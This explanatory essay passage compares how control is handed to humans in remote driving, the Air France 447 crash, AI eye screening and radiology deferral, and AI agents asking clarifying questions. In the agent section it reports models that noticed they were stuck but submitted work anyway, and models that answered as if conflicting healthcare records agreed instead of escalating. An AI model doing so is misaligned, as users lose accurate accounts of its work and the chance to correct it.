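If a car rejects or misinterprets advice, a remote driver could move it before anyone reaches it. Tesla already allows this at up to 10 mph. Brettin and colleagues warn that the connection could fail while the car is somewhere its automated driving system can't drive. The car might then hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it.

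Low speed removes much of this danger. A car at 10 mph needs only about 3 metres to stop, even when braking gently at 3 m/s². But the car could lose its connection halfway across a junction and block more lanes than before. Remote control also gives an intruder something to attack, which is one of Aurora's objections to it. And because it depends on the mobile network, it may fail in the same disasters that leave many cars stuck.

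Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the car can still perform a suitable minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. Their rule would make a lost connection less dangerous, but it might forbid remote driving in the chaotic places where a stuck car most needs it. A low speed limit might make remote driving acceptable in more of those places, although someone would have to test that at real emergency scenes.

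On Interstate 280, a remote driver might have turned the car round at walking pace long before the officer moved it. In Austin, an officer was already standing beside the car, so a quicker way for him to take the wheel would probably have saved more time than a remote driver.

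## Evidence from aviation, medicine and AI agents

A self-driving car that needs help can usually stop first, although it may block an ambulance. An airliner cannot stop in flight, while an eye clinic can often wait days for a specialist and a program that writes software can wait as long as its user likes. Comparing these settings helps to separate problems specific to traffic from those that come from handing a decision to a person.

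### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash.

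The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night in a stormy region. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot switched off and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand.

| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose sharply |
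| 11 seconds | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. To recover, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept raising it. None of the three pilots identified the stall.

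The original fault lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand speed display and at most 61 seconds on the right-hand one. According to BEA, the control system still kept the aircraft practically level, so the co-pilot needed to make only moderate corrections, mainly to stop it from rolling. The crew therefore had something close to a safe waiting state, but they had to recognise it and maintain it by hand.

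### Displays and practice

The flight computers had detected that the speed readings differed, but the cockpit's alert screen did not show this as the cause and listed only consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the co-pilot fear flying too fast, and raising the nose slows an aircraft.

The audible warnings were also unclear. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, and BEA thinks this noise may have kept the crew from recognising the stall warning. The stall warning later became misleading because the system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, and started again when the co-pilot lowered the nose and the measurements became valid. At least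 twice, he seems to have reacted to the warning by raising the nose.

The co-pilots had 2,936 and 6,547 flying hours, but neither had practised, at high altitude, manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had rehearsed a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but they knew the scenario in advance and did not face the many messages that appeared over the Atlantic. Bainbridge's warnings about unused skills and unknown faults apply here. BEA recommended adding surprise to pilots' simulator training.

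In earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise, crews hadn't used the emergency manoeuvre either, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Their aircraft still stayed close to their planned paths. This gave the investigators evidence that the crew's confusion was fairly common, though the outcome was exceptional.

In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge, who said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies plan to appeal.

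### Eye photographs in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist for review. Google developed a deep-learning system that could read the photographs on the spot.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of these clinics. The system would not grade poor-quality photographs, and patients whose photographs it rejected were sent to a specialist. Refusing to guess is sensible for any one photograph, but repeated refusals added to the nurses' work and sent more patients to the specialists whose time the system was meant to save.

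Beede and colleagues found that nurses' ability to assess the photographs varied, so the nurses couldn't always answer the question that the software had left open.

A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. Of these patients, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral because they had eye disease, poor vision or photographs the system couldn't grade. That total doesn't show how many referrals came from ungradable photographs alone.

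If the whole country screened every patient once a year and referred the same share, each ophthalmologist would receive about 945 referrals a year. Specialists in the study also checked every photograph to protect patients, so they saved no reading time while it ran.

### Dividing scans between software and doctors

A system that refuses a blurred photograph does so whether or not a doctor would do better with it. A method called learning to defer takes into account how well the doctor is likely to do, but in medicine researchers have mostly tested it on stored records and scans.

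Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of uncertainty to diagnostic software that can pass patients to a doctor. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the software passed on 36% of patients with the measure and 69% without it. Both versions had an F1 score of 0.96, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure.

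CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an existing model's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the model or on clinicians. Suppose that, among past scans with scores between 40% and 60%, the model read 70% correctly and doctors read 90% correctly. A system like this would then send new scans in that range to a doctor. It would still miss an unfamiliar disease if the scan received a confident score.

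A 2025 study, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, applied the same idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the software was better at recognising early scarring. A combined system that divided the scans accordingly reduced the need for a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%.

The study measured accuracy with the Obuchowski index, roughly the chance of ranking two patients at different stages in the right order. The system scored 0.92 on the researchers' internal test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones, despite having a feature for adapting to new data. The drop was modest, but the distribution shift was probably mild too. These figures describe how the system would have divided and diagnosed the test cases. A trial would be needed to show whether patients do as well when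 no radiologist looks at most of their scans.

### Agents that guess instead of asking

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a database. Its instructions are often incomplete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice this and ask for clarification. It used 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or made unclear. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

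The agents could ask a simulated human questions. If a question matched one of the 1,131 planted gaps, the simulated human gave the missing fact. Otherwise, it replied "irrelevant question".

| Model | Database gaps asked about | Irrelevant database questions | Coding gaps asked about | Irrelevant coding questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 44.7% | 23.5% | 43.5% |
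| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 45.7% | 27.0% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 64.4% | 36.2% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 45.7% | 34.6% | 73.7% |

With complete instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for the missing facts, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 9.4%.

Much of this drop comes from the number of gaps in each task. If an agent has a 61.2% chance of asking about each gap, it asks about all of four gaps only 14% of the time. Over three independent attempts, its chance of doing so at least once would be about 36%, close to the measured 39.3%. With only one gap per task, it would ask about that gap 61% of the time on the first attempt. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve by guessing. The test therefore shows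 that agents overlook many gaps, but the pass rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary work would fail.

Most gaps became visible only after the agent had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could examine the database, but only 11% when it had the instructions alone. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Even when Claude noticed a gap, it didn't always ask a question. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

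*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found large differences in how often AI models ask questions. Three models each ran 100 sessions of workplace tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. Companies have released newer models since, so these rates may already be out of date.

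*Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the harm from an error against the demand on a person's time, much as Chow's rule does. Some models overestimated their accuracy and others underestimated it, and this also varied by subject. A threshold for asking for help that works for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement. *AM-Bench* (2026), which uses 48 tasks with ambiguous or missing information, found that the same change to the software that manages an agent's tools could help one model and hinder another.

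Conditions can also change while an agent is working. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) describes 400 simulated episodes of healthcare administration, some with outdated records, conflicting records or a risk that appears late. The models did well on episodes without these problems but often failed to hand the others to a person. They handled outdated summaries much better than contradictions. When records conflicted, some models answered as if they agreed, and others gave a hedged answer instead of escalating.

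### Training agents to ask

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* reports that telling a model to consider its uncertainty can backfire. Training seems to work better. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model than the four in the table, with reinforcement learning. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that matched a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it also gained points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

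Under these rewards, a question can be worth asking even when it will probably be irrelevant. Counting only the points for each question, the model breaks even if its chance of finding a gap is 25%, because 0.3 × 0.25 equals 0.1 × 0.75. In a task with four gaps, each gap found adds another 0.25 at the end, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%.

After training, the model found more of the gaps, asked a smaller share of irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. That conclusion may be too strong, because each kind of task had only 30 test cases and people had planted gaps in all of them by the same procedure, so the model may partly have learned to expect gaps. Testing it on tasks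 with complete instructions would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

*CLEAT* (2026) does include complete instructions. Its trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering for 83.95% of all instructions. Because the overall figure is lower, the agent must have been right on less than 83.95% of the complete instructions, which means it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them.

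Better questions can also reduce the burden on the person answering. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions about coding tasks matched GPT-5's 36.80% success rate while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. It favoured relevant questions that the user could answer. Asking more questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse.

### Time, waiting and the person who answers

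| Setting | Time for an answer | Safe way to wait | Person who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight 447 | 46 seconds until the continuous stall warning | Level flight, with manual corrections | Professional pilots without practice in this failure at altitude |
| Thai eye clinics | Usually days or more | Yes, although the disease may progress | Specialists, who are scarce |
| Coding and database agents | As long as the user allows | Yes, the agent can pause | A user who knows the missing fact |
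| Level 3 car at speed | About 10 seconds | Only while the car can keep driving or stop safely | An ordinary driver, perhaps distracted |
| Stopped driverless taxi | Seconds to minutes | Yes, unless it is in someone's way | A trained remote worker with camera images |

More time helps, but it isn't enough. The coding agents could have asked for help at any point and often didn't. The Thai clinics had days, but too few specialists. On flight 447, the autopilot detected the fault and handed over control at once, but the crew couldn't work out what had happened. Each of these failures has a counterpart in the escalation chain for cars, from the software that misclassified Elaine Herzberg in Tempe to the overloaded human agents in San Francisco.

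Self-driving cars differ from planes in who takes control and what they can do next. Airlines can require pilots to train in simulators every year, but a carmaker is unlikely to get its customers to do so. Remote workers are employees, so the BEA's advice on training suits them better than it suits car owners. Unlike a plane in flight, a car can also stop, so in most cases it doesn't need immediate rescue. But at 75 mph its driver may have only a few seconds, so the timings from flight 447 can't be used to set a warning time for cars.

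A correct reading of a retinal image is usually still correct the next day, but advice about a gap in traffic can be wrong within seconds. A doctor can take another photograph or examine the patient, while a remote worker often has only the view that the car couldn't interpret. Doctors can also confirm many diagnoses later, which gives deferral systems training records that they don't have for new kinds of road scene. The liver system's saving of 74% to 92% therefore can't be applied to remote assistance.

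The agent studies are closest to self-driving cars in one respect, because the same software has to do the task and recognise when it can't. But the simulated human in HiL-Bench already knew the missing fact and answered every relevant question correctly, while the remote worker in Austin had to work out from images whether a school bus was loading, and got it wrong. Collisions also can't be undone, unlike many of an agent's bad edits. HiL-Bench would match remote assistance more closely if its simulated human sometimes replied late or gave a wrong answer.
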